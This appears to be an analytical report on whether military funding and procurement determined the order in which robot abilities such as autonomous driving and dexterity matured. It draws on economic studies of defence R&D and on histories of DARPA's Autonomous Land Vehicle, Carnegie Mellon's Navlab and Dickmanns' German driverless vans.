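# Does Military Demand Decide Which Robot Capabilities Arrive First?

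## What would it mean for military demand to decide the order?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a wheeled vehicle, a drone, a mechanical arm or a humanoid robot. Armed forces have funded robot research since the 1960s and now buy robots in large numbers. Civilian firms also build robots for warehouses, farms, roads and homes. The abilities these machines need matured at different times. One possible reason is that armed forces paid more for the abilities they wanted most.

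Autonomy is a robot's ability to carry out a task, especially moving through a place, without moment-to-moment human control. Its opposite is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. A simple measure of autonomy is how far a robot travels, or how long it works, before a person has to step in.

Dexterity is the ability to grasp, move and use varied objects with arms and hands. A factory arm that lifts the same car door all week has very little dexterity, because the object never varies. A fair measure is the share of attempts in which a robot completes a task with an object it has never handled before.

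Field robustness is a robot's ability to keep working in places that nobody has prepared for it, despite conditions such as mud, dust, heat, rubble and radio jamming. Its marker is the number of hours the robot works outside the laboratory between breakdowns or rescues.

These abilities sometimes overlap. A bomb-disposal robot on a cable can be very robust without any autonomy. But a teleoperated vehicle stops when jamming cuts its radio link, and some autonomy may be the only way to make it robust.

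### Research money, orders and war

"Military demand" covers defence research funding, procurement and urgent wartime need. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, by the economist Vernon Ruttan (2006), describes how all three affected the early electronics industry. Research funding pays people to find out whether something can work. By 1953 the US Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. Procurement is the purchase of finished equipment for use. As late as 1960, defence and defence-related buyers accounted for almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales, and orders on that scale gave manufacturers the practice that brings costs down. Urgent wartime need arises when forces already fighting want equipment soon and will accept crude versions. The nearest case in Ruttan's history is the Korean War, which led IBM to enter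 the computer market with a machine originally called the Defense Calculator.

Each kind of military demand rewards something different. A research sponsor can fund work on a difficult ability for decades without anyone buying a robot. A procurement office wants reliability at a known price, and a unit at the front wants whatever it can get next month.

DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, sponsors research but does not buy the finished products. It was created in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. It has no laboratories of its own, so its programme managers, who usually stay for three to five years, contract the work out to companies, universities and other research bodies. They typically fund an idea just long enough to learn whether it is feasible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) attributes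 the limits of this role to the way the Pentagon, the US defence department, divides its research budget by stage. Nearly all of DARPA's money falls between basic research and "advanced technology development". The Army, Navy and Air Force usually pay for the later stages, which are prototypes close to the final product, full system development and the purchase itself. DARPA's charter, the Department of Defense's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (2013), tells its director to look "beyond today's known needs and requirements". DARPA can therefore fund things the military has not asked for, and a successful project can end without a customer. DARPA gives its budget for fiscal year 2026 as $4.322 billion, which is large for research but small for a military.

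Stealth aircraft, which are very hard to see on radar, are an example of the handover. Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* describes how DARPA paid for a small demonstrator, which flew in 1977. The Air Force doubted that a stealth plane was worth having, and agreed to support the work only if the money did not come out of its own programmes, especially the F-16 fighter. Senior civilians at the Pentagon pushed the project through. After the test flights, the Air Force took over the project and bought the aircraft. It received its first F-117A in 1981 and had deployed 59 by 1990.

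Most DARPA projects do not have the backing of a defence secretary's staff. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, examined ten DARPA programmes to see what helped a technology reach military users. It found that demand for the planned technology was one of the two most important factors, and that this demand was generally visible when the programme began. A DARPA contract is therefore poor evidence that any armed force was waiting to buy the technology. The report counted military and commercial demand together, so it does not show which mattered more.

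### Three dates for every ability

A robot capability has at least three arrival dates. First demonstration is when someone shows it working once. Routine use begins when somebody who needs the capability relies on it daily, and volume use begins when people use it in the thousands. The sponsor who deserves the credit can differ from one date to the next.

Military demand played a role at different stages for the transistor and the internet. Bell Laboratories built the first working transistor in 1947, in a civilian programme to improve telephone equipment, and military buyers then dominated demand for semiconductors well into the 1970s. The military paid for the internet's early development through DARPA, then called ARPA, which publicly demonstrated the computer network ARPANET in 1972. By Ruttan's account, use grew rapidly only in 1994, when millions of civilians came online with an easy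 web browser. The military also paid for the F-117A aircraft all the way from demonstrator to service, but only 59 had been deployed by 1990, far short of volume use.

The same confusion can arise with robots. DARPA's driverless-car races in the 2000s are evidence about how driverless cars were first demonstrated, but they are very little evidence about who brought them into daily service.

### A strong claim and a weak one

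The strong claim is that the three abilities would have matured in a different order without military demand. The weak claim is that military demand brought some of them forward by years. People easily infer the strong claim from the weak one, but simple algebra shows how much more the strong claim requires.

Let $T$ be the year in which an ability reached a given stage, and $C$ the year in which it would have reached that stage without military demand. The weak claim needs only that $C - T$ is greater than zero for at least one ability. Now suppose that autonomy ($A$) arrived before dexterity ($D$). Military demand decided that order only if $C_A$ is later than $C_D$, which is the same as

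$$(C_A - T_A) - (C_D - T_D) > T_D - T_A.$$

For military demand to have decided the order, the head start it gave autonomy over dexterity must be longer than the gap between their arrivals. In a hypothetical case, autonomy arrived fifteen years before dexterity, and military money sped up autonomy by ten years but didn't affect dexterity. Without that money, autonomy would still have come first by five years. The weak claim, that military demand sped up autonomy, would be true in this case, but the strong claim, that it decided the order, would be false.

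The left-hand side can also grow if military demand held dexterity back. *Review article* (Brauer, 2007), a hostile review of the book in which Ruttan set out his case at length, suggests that defence projects did something like this in computing by drawing researchers away from civilian work they would otherwise have done.

Ruttan's claims about how much of a head start military demand gives a technology vary in strength. In passages that Brauer quotes, he holds that nuclear power "would not have been developed at all" without military procurement, and that the internet would have come perhaps a decade or more later. If a decade is typical, which is a guess, military demand could easily reverse a gap of three or four years between two technologies, but probably not one of thirty. Brauer's main complaint is that Ruttan follows each technology as it did develop and never seriously examines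 how it might have developed otherwise. J. C. R. Licklider, whose ideas lay behind the ARPANET, published them in 1960, two years before ARPA hired him, and Brauer sees no reason why a civilian body such as the National Science Foundation could not have paid for the same research.

That criticism is fair, though Brauer's alternative histories are no better tested than Ruttan's. He finds it "inconceivable" that Licklider would have dropped his idea without military money. He may be right, but that doesn't tell us how long the work would have taken with a poorer sponsor. Comparing countries with large and small defence budgets would help. Mowery (2010), in *Military R&D and Innovation*, found very little work of that kind and warned that the American experience, which most of the literature is based on, may not generalise.

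Military demand can also change which version of a technology becomes standard without changing when the technology arrives. The US Navy chose a light-water reactor for its first nuclear submarine, and by Ruttan's account the design of the early civilian plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, followed directly from that choice. Light-water designs then became the industry standard. Civilian versions of a robot first designed for soldiers might likewise keep military design choices.

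### Other reasons for the same order

The obvious rival explanation is that robot capabilities arrive in order of technical difficulty. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give a machine the perception and movement of a one-year-old, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and cannot explain how, which makes these skills hard to program.

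Taken literally, Moravec's paradox explains why good draughts programs came before good robots of any sort. It does not rank the robots' abilities, because moving about and handling things are both hard. Explaining why autonomy would come before dexterity requires a further claim, that handling things is harder because a hand must deal with the friction, weight, softness and slipping of what it touches, while a vehicle mostly avoids contact. This claim is plausible, but it is not part of Moravec's point and needs its own evidence.

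Civilian markets may instead have decided the order, with each ability maturing once enough ordinary customers would pay for it and armed forces adopting it afterwards. Military technology that passes to civilian use is called spin-off, and civilian technology that passes to military use is called spin-on. Some economists, including Acosta, Coronado and colleagues (2020) in *Civil-Military Patents and Technological Knowledge Flows into the Leading Defense Firms*, call the latter "spin in". The microwave oven, which came out of radar research, is the classic spin-off. Brauer offers the shipping container as an example of spin-on, since it transformed civilian freight and military logistics gained enormously from it. The balance between the two has probably shifted. Ruttan thought the belief in automatic spin-off belonged to the decades after 1945, when the United States dominated world technology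 and defence dominated American technology, and he expected defence to contribute less in future. An explanation that fits the robots of the 1980s may therefore not fit those of the 2020s.

A last possibility is that no robot customer, military or civilian, mattered very much. Phone makers drove down the price of cameras, batteries and motion sensors, video game players paid for fast graphics processors, and researchers working on images and text developed neural networks that learn from examples. Once all this was cheap, anyone could build a better robot.

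Each explanation leaves different traces.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Military demand | Military money or orders come before the advance; the ability with the most military backing leads; designs and engineers then move to civilian firms | Abilities that armed forces paid for and did not get; abilities that matured without them |
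| Technical difficulty | The same order in every country and under every sponsor | A harder ability arrives first wherever someone pays enough |
| Civilian markets | Advances follow civilian sales; armed forces adapt commercial products | Routine military use years before any civilian customer appears |
| Cheap parts and learning methods | Abilities arrive close together, soon after prices fall, for soldiers and civilians alike | Long gaps between abilities that depend on the same parts |

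A single failed project is weak evidence against the military explanation. DARPA once paid for a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam, until a director who thought it a "damn fool" project shut it down, according to the Congressional Research Service. A brief experiment that its own sponsor cancelled shows only that military funding does not always succeed. Decades of serious funding without a usable result would be much stronger evidence against the explanation.

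Successes are also hard to interpret, because sponsors choose what to fund. Cheney and Van Atta regard picking problems that are both important and solvable within a programme's time and budget as a key part of DARPA's skill. If DARPA is good at spotting abilities that are nearly achievable, advances will follow its funding even where the funding made little difference. The published record is also skewed towards successes, which Cheney and Van Atta note DARPA publicises more than its failures. GAO could not establish how many of the 150 programmes that DARPA completed between 2010 and 2014 had reached users, because the agency's definitions of success were inconsistent.

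More than one explanation can be true. Difficulty could have set the order in which abilities arrived while military money changed the dates, which would make the weak claim true and the strong one false. The most useful cases for telling the explanations apart are those in which armed forces paid for two abilities over the same years and got only one.

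## Does defence money change which technologies advance?

Economists have studied how much defence money increases research more often than whether it changes what is researched. Even the increase is hard to measure. Governments fund some industries because they are thriving and others because they are in trouble, so comparing well-funded and poorly funded industries confuses the effect of the money with the reasons for spending it.

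Defence money may also not increase the total amount of research. A firm may let the state pay for work it would have paid for itself, or a defence project may hire the engineers a civilian project needed, as Brauer suggests happened in computing. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public money leads firms to spend more of their own money on research.

### How much private research follows public money?

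Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked for crowding in using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France. They compared privately funded research with the government funding the same industry or firm had received earlier. To separate the effect of the money from the reasons for spending it, they used an instrumental variable, which changes government funding but should not affect private research in any other way. Their instrument was the predicted defence research funding for each industry.

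When a government raises its military research budget after a terrorist attack, aerospace usually gets a large part of the money and textiles very little. Aerospace's predicted funding therefore rises even if its firms have had no new ideas that year. If those firms then spend more on research, the government's money is the likely cause. But a government that fears war may also order more weapons, and firms may be responding partly to those orders.

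On average, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, and the extra private research raised productivity.

If the government spends \$100 million a year on research in an industry and firms spend \$200 million, a 10 percent increase in government spending, or \$10 million, would lead firms to add another \$10 million to \$12 million. Total research would grow by at least \$20 million a year, twice what the government added.

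Now imagine that the money goes to two robot abilities instead, \$300 million a year to each, divided in the same way. Navigation needs \$2 billion of research before anyone can rely on it daily, and handling objects needs \$6 billion. Navigation then arrives in just under seven years and handling in twenty. If the government raises its spending on handling by 10 percent, handling arrives in just under nineteen years, still twelve years after navigation.

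To catch up with navigation, handling would need \$900 million a year. Let $k$ be the multiple by which the government increases its spending on handling, and assume that the relationship Moretti and colleagues measured holds for very large increases too. Then

$$100k + 200k^{0.55} = 900,$$

which gives a $k$ of about 4.5. The government would have to spend four and a half times as much on handling while leaving navigation alone. Real research doesn't turn into abilities at a fixed price, so the numbers are only an illustration. But they show why crowding in can support the weak claim, that military money brought an ability forward, without supporting the strong claim that it decided the order. The strong claim needs military money to have favoured one ability very heavily. Industry statistics are too coarse to reveal that, because research on robot navigation and research on robot hands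 can count towards the same industry.

### Weaker results for defence research in the United States

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, reached a less favourable result for defence. They collected the research budgets that Congress approved for five large federal agencies, including the Pentagon and NASA, for every fiscal year from 1947 to 2019. They found 257 large changes and used budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to work out the reason for each. They excluded 46 that Congress had made in response to short-run economic conditions, such as a recession, and followed the economy for 15 years after each of the remaining changes.

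Fieldhouse and Mertens used total factor productivity as their main measure, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. When new non-defence funding raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1 percent, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 percent. After an equivalent rise in defence funding, productivity was higher from roughly the second year to the eighth, but they found no lasting gain.

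Private research followed a similar path. For each dollar added to the stock of defence research, firms' own stock of research was up to 85 cents higher after about five years, but it later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. The early rise fits the crowding in that Moretti and colleagues found, but the later fall suggests that it did not last in the United States. Perhaps firms did some of their research earlier than planned and then cut back.

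Fieldhouse and Mertens offer two explanations for the difference between defence and non-defence research. The first is that secrecy slows the spread of military knowledge. The second is that defence money goes mostly to developing particular products, which received up to 66 cents of each extra dollar, while up to 32 cents of each extra non-defence dollar went to basic research, which other people can build on more easily. They add that the benefits of defence research may take longer than 15 years to appear.

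However, business productivity is a poor measure of military abilities. A robot that can cross a minefield doesn't raise business productivity until a civilian firm finds a use for the same technology. The result is therefore stronger evidence against large civilian spin-offs than against the idea that military money speeds up the development of what the military wants.

### What happens when the buyer names the product

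If military demand decides which abilities come first, asking for a particular technology should help produce it. The US Air Force created a good test of this in 2018, when it changed part of its Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small firms for early development work.

In the programme's conventional competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a durable coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the new open competitions, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Both kinds ran at the same time and used the same review process. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, used the review scores to estimate the effect of winning an award.

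Several evaluators scored each proposal separately on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the scores and funded the highest-scoring proposals first until the money ran out. Firms just above the cutoff were therefore much like firms just below it, except that they won funding. Howell and colleagues compared the two groups using a method called regression discontinuity, and found no sign that anyone had manipulated the scores to help a favoured firm win.

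Howell and colleagues' main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Of these, 1,227 entered conventional competitions and 1,056 entered open ones. They followed the firms until January 2023. The table gives each effect as the percentage-point change in a firm's chance of reaching that outcome.

| Outcome after the competition | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning a conventional award | Effect of winning an open award |
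|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract from outside the programme | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| At least two further small-business research awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

Open awards raised the first four outcomes, even though they were worth only about \$50,000 each, compared with \$150,000 for conventional awards. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of the four. They mainly helped firms win more conventional awards, and even for that the statistical evidence is fairly weak in this sample.

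The version published in 2025 reaches the same conclusions. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, its authors' summary for Microeconomic Insights, gives the same main effects, rounded to 11 points for defence contracts, 12 for venture capital and 9 for patents. Both the 2024 manuscript and the summary describe the venture capital effect as 178 percent of the average, but the manuscript's own table shows 12 points on an average of 9.2 percent, which is about 130 percent.

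These estimates are imprecise because few firms were near each cutoff. They could not rule out that a conventional award raised a firm's chance of a defence contract by as much as 7 percentage points. Howell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all 21,365 proposals in their data, some from as early as 2003. Conventional awards then lowered the chance by an estimated 2 points, and any benefit was probably small, while open awards still did clearly better.

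The freedom to propose an idea seems to matter in itself, apart from the kinds of firms that open competitions attract. Entrants to open competitions were more often based in centres of venture capital, and more of them had already raised it. That difference alone might explain why open competitions did better. But Howell and colleagues also looked at 507 firms that had entered a conventional competition and later entered an open one, and for these firms winning the open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 16 percentage points. Winners of conventional competitions also did better on patents when the Air Force had described the technology less narrowly.

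The robot and weapons company Anduril is the best-known winner of an open award. The award, made in 2019, was its first contract with the US government, and by 2023 it had at least \$756 million in defence contracts. In 2024 the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Anduril already had private investors, so it might well have succeeded without the award.

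These results fit poorly with the idea that the buyer sets the direction of technology. The Air Force got more by choosing among technologies that firms were already developing, often for civilian customers, than by describing what it wanted. Howell and colleagues think open competitions work because they let firms propose uses that the military had not considered. That is a route for spin-on, and the advantage of open awards was larger among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry.

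The study has limits as evidence about robots. It covers small first awards to small firms, and it tracks firms rather than technologies, so a firm's later contract may be for something else. It also provides little evidence about programmes that fund one difficult ability for decades. Although a narrow request for a new coating may be a bad way to find inventions, a broad and well-funded request for a self-driving vehicle could still change what engineers work on.

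### Who sets the research agenda?

Researchers can also influence what the military asks for. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied calls for proposals that the Pentagon published between 2007 and 2023. They narrowed 46,175 documents from a government database to 7,187 Pentagon PDFs. They used software to search the files, sort them by theme and find calls that the Pentagon had reissued year after year, then read a selection closely.

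Widder and colleagues describe what they found as "mutual enlistment". The Pentagon bases its funding calls partly on what researchers already find promising, and researchers seeking the money present their work as useful to the military. In a 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, the Pentagon invited ambitious "blue sky" research with no particular product in mind, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. Widder and colleagues also found a recurring argument in the calls, which they name "one small problem". The Pentagon praises recent progress, then uses a remaining difficulty to justify more funding.

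Their concern is largely moral, since they think the label "basic research" lets academics avoid thinking about military uses. But the finding also bears on whether defence money causes advances. Because the Pentagon readily picks up popular ideas and DARPA prefers solvable problems, defence money may often arrive just before an advance that was coming anyway.

The influence may be stronger in one direction than the other, and Widder and colleagues did not try to measure either. They read a selection of funding calls and did not count how often the pattern appears. The calls also show only what an agency hoped to fund, not which proposals won or whether the research would have gone ahead with civilian money.

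Universities can still depend heavily on the Pentagon. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of robotics, gets 42 percent of its research funding from it, according to Widder and colleagues. A department that relies that heavily on one sponsor has good reason to keep working on problems the sponsor likes, whoever thought of them first.

### The pull of a future order

Military buyers may have more influence through what they promise to buy. Unlike a research grant, a research contract may lead to an order for the finished product, which the government often gives to the firm that did the research, without a new competition. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) calls this "guaranteed demand". On average, the contractors in the study received \$18 million a year in research contracts and \$93 million in later orders for products and services.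 A firm may therefore spend its own money on research to improve its chances of winning these orders.

NASA's search for a new Moon lander shows how strong this incentive can be. In 2021 NASA gave SpaceX alone a \$2.9 billion development contract. Its rival Blue Origin then offered to cover up to \$2 billion of the costs if NASA would let it stay in the competition. Belenzon and Cioaca attribute the offer to the billions of dollars in future orders that the winner could expect.

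To see whether firms in general behave this way, they matched government contracts from 1980 to 2015 with the research records of thousands of companies listed on the US stock market. The contracts came from civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon. In the 2023 revision of their paper, an extra \$10 million in research contracts led a company to spend \$4.7 million more of its own money on research. Its scientists published 3 percent more papers and it employed 10 percent more renowned scientists, but it did not produce more patents.

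The published version, *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (2025), uses a revised set of contracts and finds the effect mainly in large companies that both do research and manufacture the results. That fits the explanation, because a company with no factory has less to gain from the promise of a production order. But research contracts do not state this promise, so Belenzon and Cioaca had to infer it from where the effect was strong and where it was weak.

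Investors also seem to value the promise. Cioaca (2025), in *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation*, found that when the government announced a research contract, the company's market value rose on average by 19 times the revenue that the contract itself could bring. But the gains were very uneven. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, found that only 7.5 percent of firms ever received a contract in the most valuable quarter. Returns were linked to later production contracts only when the government had awarded the research contract without competition to a large firm or to one that could also manufacture.

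Guaranteed demand and the Air Force results are compatible, because in both cases firms respond to the orders they hope to win. Howell and colleagues argue that a \$50,000 open award is powerful partly because investors see it as a first step towards much larger defence contracts. The two cases differ in who proposes the product and which firms benefit.

Both kinds of evidence concern how much firms invest, and neither shows that guaranteed demand made one technology overtake another. The effect has also weakened because the government has increasingly separated research contracts from production orders since the 1980s. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 pushed agencies towards commercial products and away from those built to special government requirements. The promise of an order probably did more for the technologies of the 1960s than it does for most robots today.

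### Integrated circuits, and how robots differ

The integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on a single chip, is probably the strongest example of government orders determining how fast a technology advanced. Its first major uses included the guidance computers of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, and of NASA's Apollo spacecraft. Both computers had to be small, light and very reliable, and their buyers cared far more about this than about price.

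The economist David Mowery, whom Belenzon and Cioaca cite, has argued that the contract to supply components for missile guidance was the "prize" that led Texas Instruments to develop the integrated circuit. Howell and colleagues also draw on Mowery's work to describe how large orders for transistors and integrated circuits in the 1950s and 1960s lowered prices and improved quality until commercial manufacturers could use the parts too.

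This is good evidence that orders can bring a technology into high-volume use sooner. It is weaker evidence that military demand does so, because NASA is a civilian agency, although Apollo had a strong Cold War motive. It also concerns only one technology. To show that orders determined which technology arrived first, we would need a second one that was equally close to being useful and fell behind because nobody placed similar orders for it.

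Robots share some of the conditions that made the case of computer chips so strong. Armed forces will pay a high price for a machine that can go where a soldier would probably die, just as missile designers paid for light computers. They also want some abilities before ordinary customers do, such as continuing to move when an enemy jams the radio. Military orders could give manufacturers early practice in building those abilities, as missile orders did for chip makers.

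Military buyers do not dominate robotics the way they dominated semiconductors in 1960. Factories and warehouses also buy robots, and they were using mechanical arms long before the war in Ukraine. Where civilian customers are already paying for a capability, extra military orders should have much less effect on when it arrives.

Chips were also components, so a cheaper and more reliable circuit was useful in a missile, a spacecraft or an office computer. A robot is a whole machine, and a military one may carry armour or special radios that a farmer would not pay for. Military orders are more likely to help civilian robots when they lower the cost of something both kinds need, such as a motor, a sensor or navigation software.

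The link between research and purchase is often weaker for robots as well. Because DARPA does not buy finished machines, a company that wins one of its robot research contracts has less reason to expect a production order than Texas Instruments had with the missile programme. If guaranteed demand works as Belenzon and Cioaca think, an armed service that plans to buy a robot should attract more private money to develop it than DARPA can with a research contract of the same size.

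## Did defence funding bring autonomous driving first?

Self-driving vehicles support the military explanation only in part, though they look like the best evidence for it. DARPA paid for well-known projects in the 1980s, and Google later hired engineers who had competed in DARPA's races. But a German group also built a driverless van in the 1980s, largely with civilian research money, and the American forces have spent more than twenty years trying to buy driverless vehicles, with little success.

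In the 1970s, Moravec's robot cart at Stanford University took about ten minutes to move one metre, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). Outdoors it went about 15 metres before becoming confused, usually by shadows. In the same decade, engineers at a civilian Japanese government laboratory fitted cameras to a car, which followed guide rails or painted lines. The National Research Council gives its speed as up to 30 km/h, but the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns gives about 10 km/h in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (2015). On a loose definition of autonomous driving, then, a civilian sponsor had already paid for the first demonstration.

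### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a large programme to develop faster computers and artificial intelligence. To persuade Congress to fund it, DARPA promised three military applications: a planning system for the Navy, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), a robot scout that would cross a battlefield and report what it found. The Good Science Project, which studies how research funding works, has published a history of all three.

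DARPA hoped the ALV would eventually travel more than 30 miles in one trip, at almost 40 miles per hour. Its plan called for 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, with off-road driving at 5 km/h from 1987. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won a 42-month contract worth \$10.6 million, and the University of Maryland supplied much of the early vision software. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes the first public test, in which the vehicle had to follow a road with no obstacles.

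The ALV covered about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. Its software found the edges of the road in each camera picture, worked out the centre and steered towards it. Even at this speed, the computers could not always keep up with the vehicle. When a picture was late or looked wrong, a second program steered using the road found in earlier pictures. The vehicle steered by camera for about 85 percent of the distance. The National Research Council counts this as roughly a thousandfold gain in speed over earlier robots.

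By 1987 the ALV had reached 20 km/h on roads, and that August it made the first cross-country drive by a vehicle relying on its own sensors. Over the following year it steered around bushes, rocks and gullies at 3.5 to 5 km/h and completed about three quarters of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h. But the engineers had picked routes without obstacles under two or three feet high, which the laser scanner could not detect, so these speeds are weak evidence of how the ALV would have coped with unknown ground.

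The demonstrations became a problem. DARPA brought the first one forward by six months, then added more and invited the press. Martin Marietta sometimes began preparing for a demonstration half a year ahead, and once ran 400 tests in two months. One piece of obstacle-avoidance software worked on the demonstration road but failed in a car park. In late 1987 Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University complained to a DARPA review panel that the programme was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones. It cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than \$13 million on the first phase.

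The Army did nothing to save the ALV. The leaders who could have ordered a robotic combat vehicle did not want one. They had no requirement for it and had not helped to pay for the early work. One officer objected that the ALV was an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. Other parts of the Army were more interested. An Army engineering laboratory managed the contract, and Leighty and Lane describe a partnership in which the Army's tank command would build DARPA's technology into demonstrations for possible users.

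DARPA funded the other two applications in the same years as the ALV, so they make a useful comparison. The Navy was eager for its planning system, which cut some tasks from 15 hours to 90 minutes and was in use within five years. The Air Force was just as keen on the pilot's assistant. McDonnell and Lockheed each offered to cover half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the order for a new fighter. This is the "guaranteed demand" that Belenzon and Cioaca describe, and the ALV had nothing like it. Despite this demand, the pilot's assistant never entered service either, because the technology was not ready in time.

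### Navlab and the value of a looser contract

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's research on computer vision, suspected early on that Martin Marietta would be too busy passing demonstrations to try new methods. He wanted to see what a university could do with much less money, and chose Carnegie Mellon. Around 1986 DARPA set aside \$1.2 million for two test vehicles. The first, Navlab, was a van with room for computers and the students who programmed them, so the students could fix mistakes during a drive. Because Carnegie Mellon had no yearly speed targets, its researchers could test a slow but accurate method and wait for faster computers.

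Their largest advance came from a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau. His program, ALVINN, was a small neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving. Earlier programmers had tuned their software by hand for each kind of road, whereas ALVINN learned which features of the picture mattered. The National Research Council credits it with raising road speeds from 20 km/h to more than 80 km/h by 1991. In 1995 Pomerleau and another student travelled from Washington to San Diego in a later Navlab, which steered itself for 98 percent of the way. Dickmanns notes on his website, Dyna-Vision, that the system controlled only the steering.

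Navlab supports the weak claim that military money made autonomous driving arrive earlier. DARPA paid for the vehicle Pomerleau needed to test his idea, though it had not asked for a neural network. DARPA specified the ALV in detail and got demonstrations, while the looser Navlab contract produced a new method. Two projects alone prove little, but the contrast resembles what Howell and colleagues found when the Air Force let small firms propose their own ideas.

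### A German van on the motorway

Dickmanns joined a new university in Munich in 1975. The German armed forces run it to educate their officers, but he was free to choose his own research. He expected commercial demand to make microprocessors ten times more powerful every four or five years, and concluded that computers would be able to interpret video in real time within a few decades.

He also chose an easy place to drive. A motorway has no pedestrians, crossroads or traffic lights, and German engineers lay out its bends according to a known rule. Curvature changes at a steady rate along each section, so two numbers are enough to describe the road just ahead. If $C_0$ is the curvature at the vehicle and $C_1$ is the rate at which it changes, the curvature at a distance $l$ ahead is

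$$C(l) = C_0 + C_1 l.$$

The software used this equation and a model of the van's movement to predict where the lane edges would appear in the next picture. It searched only small windows around those positions. If an edge appeared slightly to one side of its predicted position, the software used the difference to correct its estimates of the road and of the van's position and speed. It could then discard the picture. Because the software ignored most of each image, about a dozen ordinary processors could complete the whole cycle every 80 milliseconds. According to Dickmanns, the early computers on the ALV needed many seconds or even minutes to analyse one full image.

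In 1987 his van, VaMoRs, reached 96 km/h on a stretch of motorway that had not yet opened. That was as fast as its engine allowed and almost five times the ALV's best speed. But VaMoRs had an easier task, because its road was empty. It could not detect obstacles, and the National Research Council notes that shadows, puddles and dirt could confuse it. The ALV was avoiding obstacles on roads and crossing open country in the same year.

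The sponsors were military, civilian and corporate. Dickmanns bought the van with his institute's start-up money, so the defence ministry paid for it indirectly, through the university. Germany's civilian research ministry paid for the first outside project, from 1982 to 1984, and the German Science Foundation supported the work from 1984 to 1991. Daimler-Benz joined in 1986, in a project that the research ministry also backed. Meanwhile, the defence ministry funded related research, including work on unsurfaced roads.

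The armed forces also helped, at almost no cost, by allowing VaMoRs to drive itself in public traffic. The vehicle had a military number plate and did not need a civilian permit, so a military licensing officer who had followed the project for six years could give permission in 1992. Dickmanns believes it was the first road vehicle in the world with such permission.

The German and American groups worked independently. According to Dickmanns, they learned of each other only in 1984, at a NATO workshop, because DARPA had kept the ALV secret and his own plan was an internal document. When two groups with different sponsors make similar progress within a few years, a shared cause is likely. Cheaper computing is the obvious candidate, but it cannot be the only cause. The National Research Council estimates that road-following speeds rose about ten thousandfold between 1980 and 1989, while the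 computing power on such robots rose about two hundredfold. Better sensors and methods must account for much of the difference.

### What the car makers paid for

Europe's car makers, led by Daimler-Benz, launched their own research programme, PROMETHEUS, in 1986. It was far larger than the ALV. The University of Portsmouth's *European Eureka Project* puts PROMETHEUS's funding at €749 million, and Cerritos College's *European ITS Program* puts it at \$700 million over seven years. But PROMETHEUS covered much more than self-driving, including roadside information systems and radio links between cars. Senior industry managers did not accept autonomous driving as an official goal until 1991, after a Daimler-Benz van followed a car at up to 60 km/h in a demonstration in Turin.

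Daimler-Benz then wanted a passenger car that could carry guests. In *Evolution of the "4-D Approach" to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles*, Dickmanns (2024) recalls that he agreed to try if the project would fund twenty researchers, and was surprised when it did. In October 1994 two Mercedes saloons drove themselves in normal traffic on a three-lane motorway near Paris. They reached the French limit of 130 km/h, followed other vehicles and changed lanes once the safety driver had agreed. Together they covered more than 1,000 kilometres under computer control.

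A year later, one of the cars travelled from Munich to Odense in Denmark, driving itself for more than 1,600 kilometres, about 95 percent of the distance attempted, and at times reaching almost 180 km/h. It could not handle roadworks, because German road crews mark temporary lanes in yellow and its black-and-white cameras could not distinguish these markings from the old white lines. The trip was a very good demonstration, but the car was not ready for routine use because it still needed a person ready to take over at any moment.

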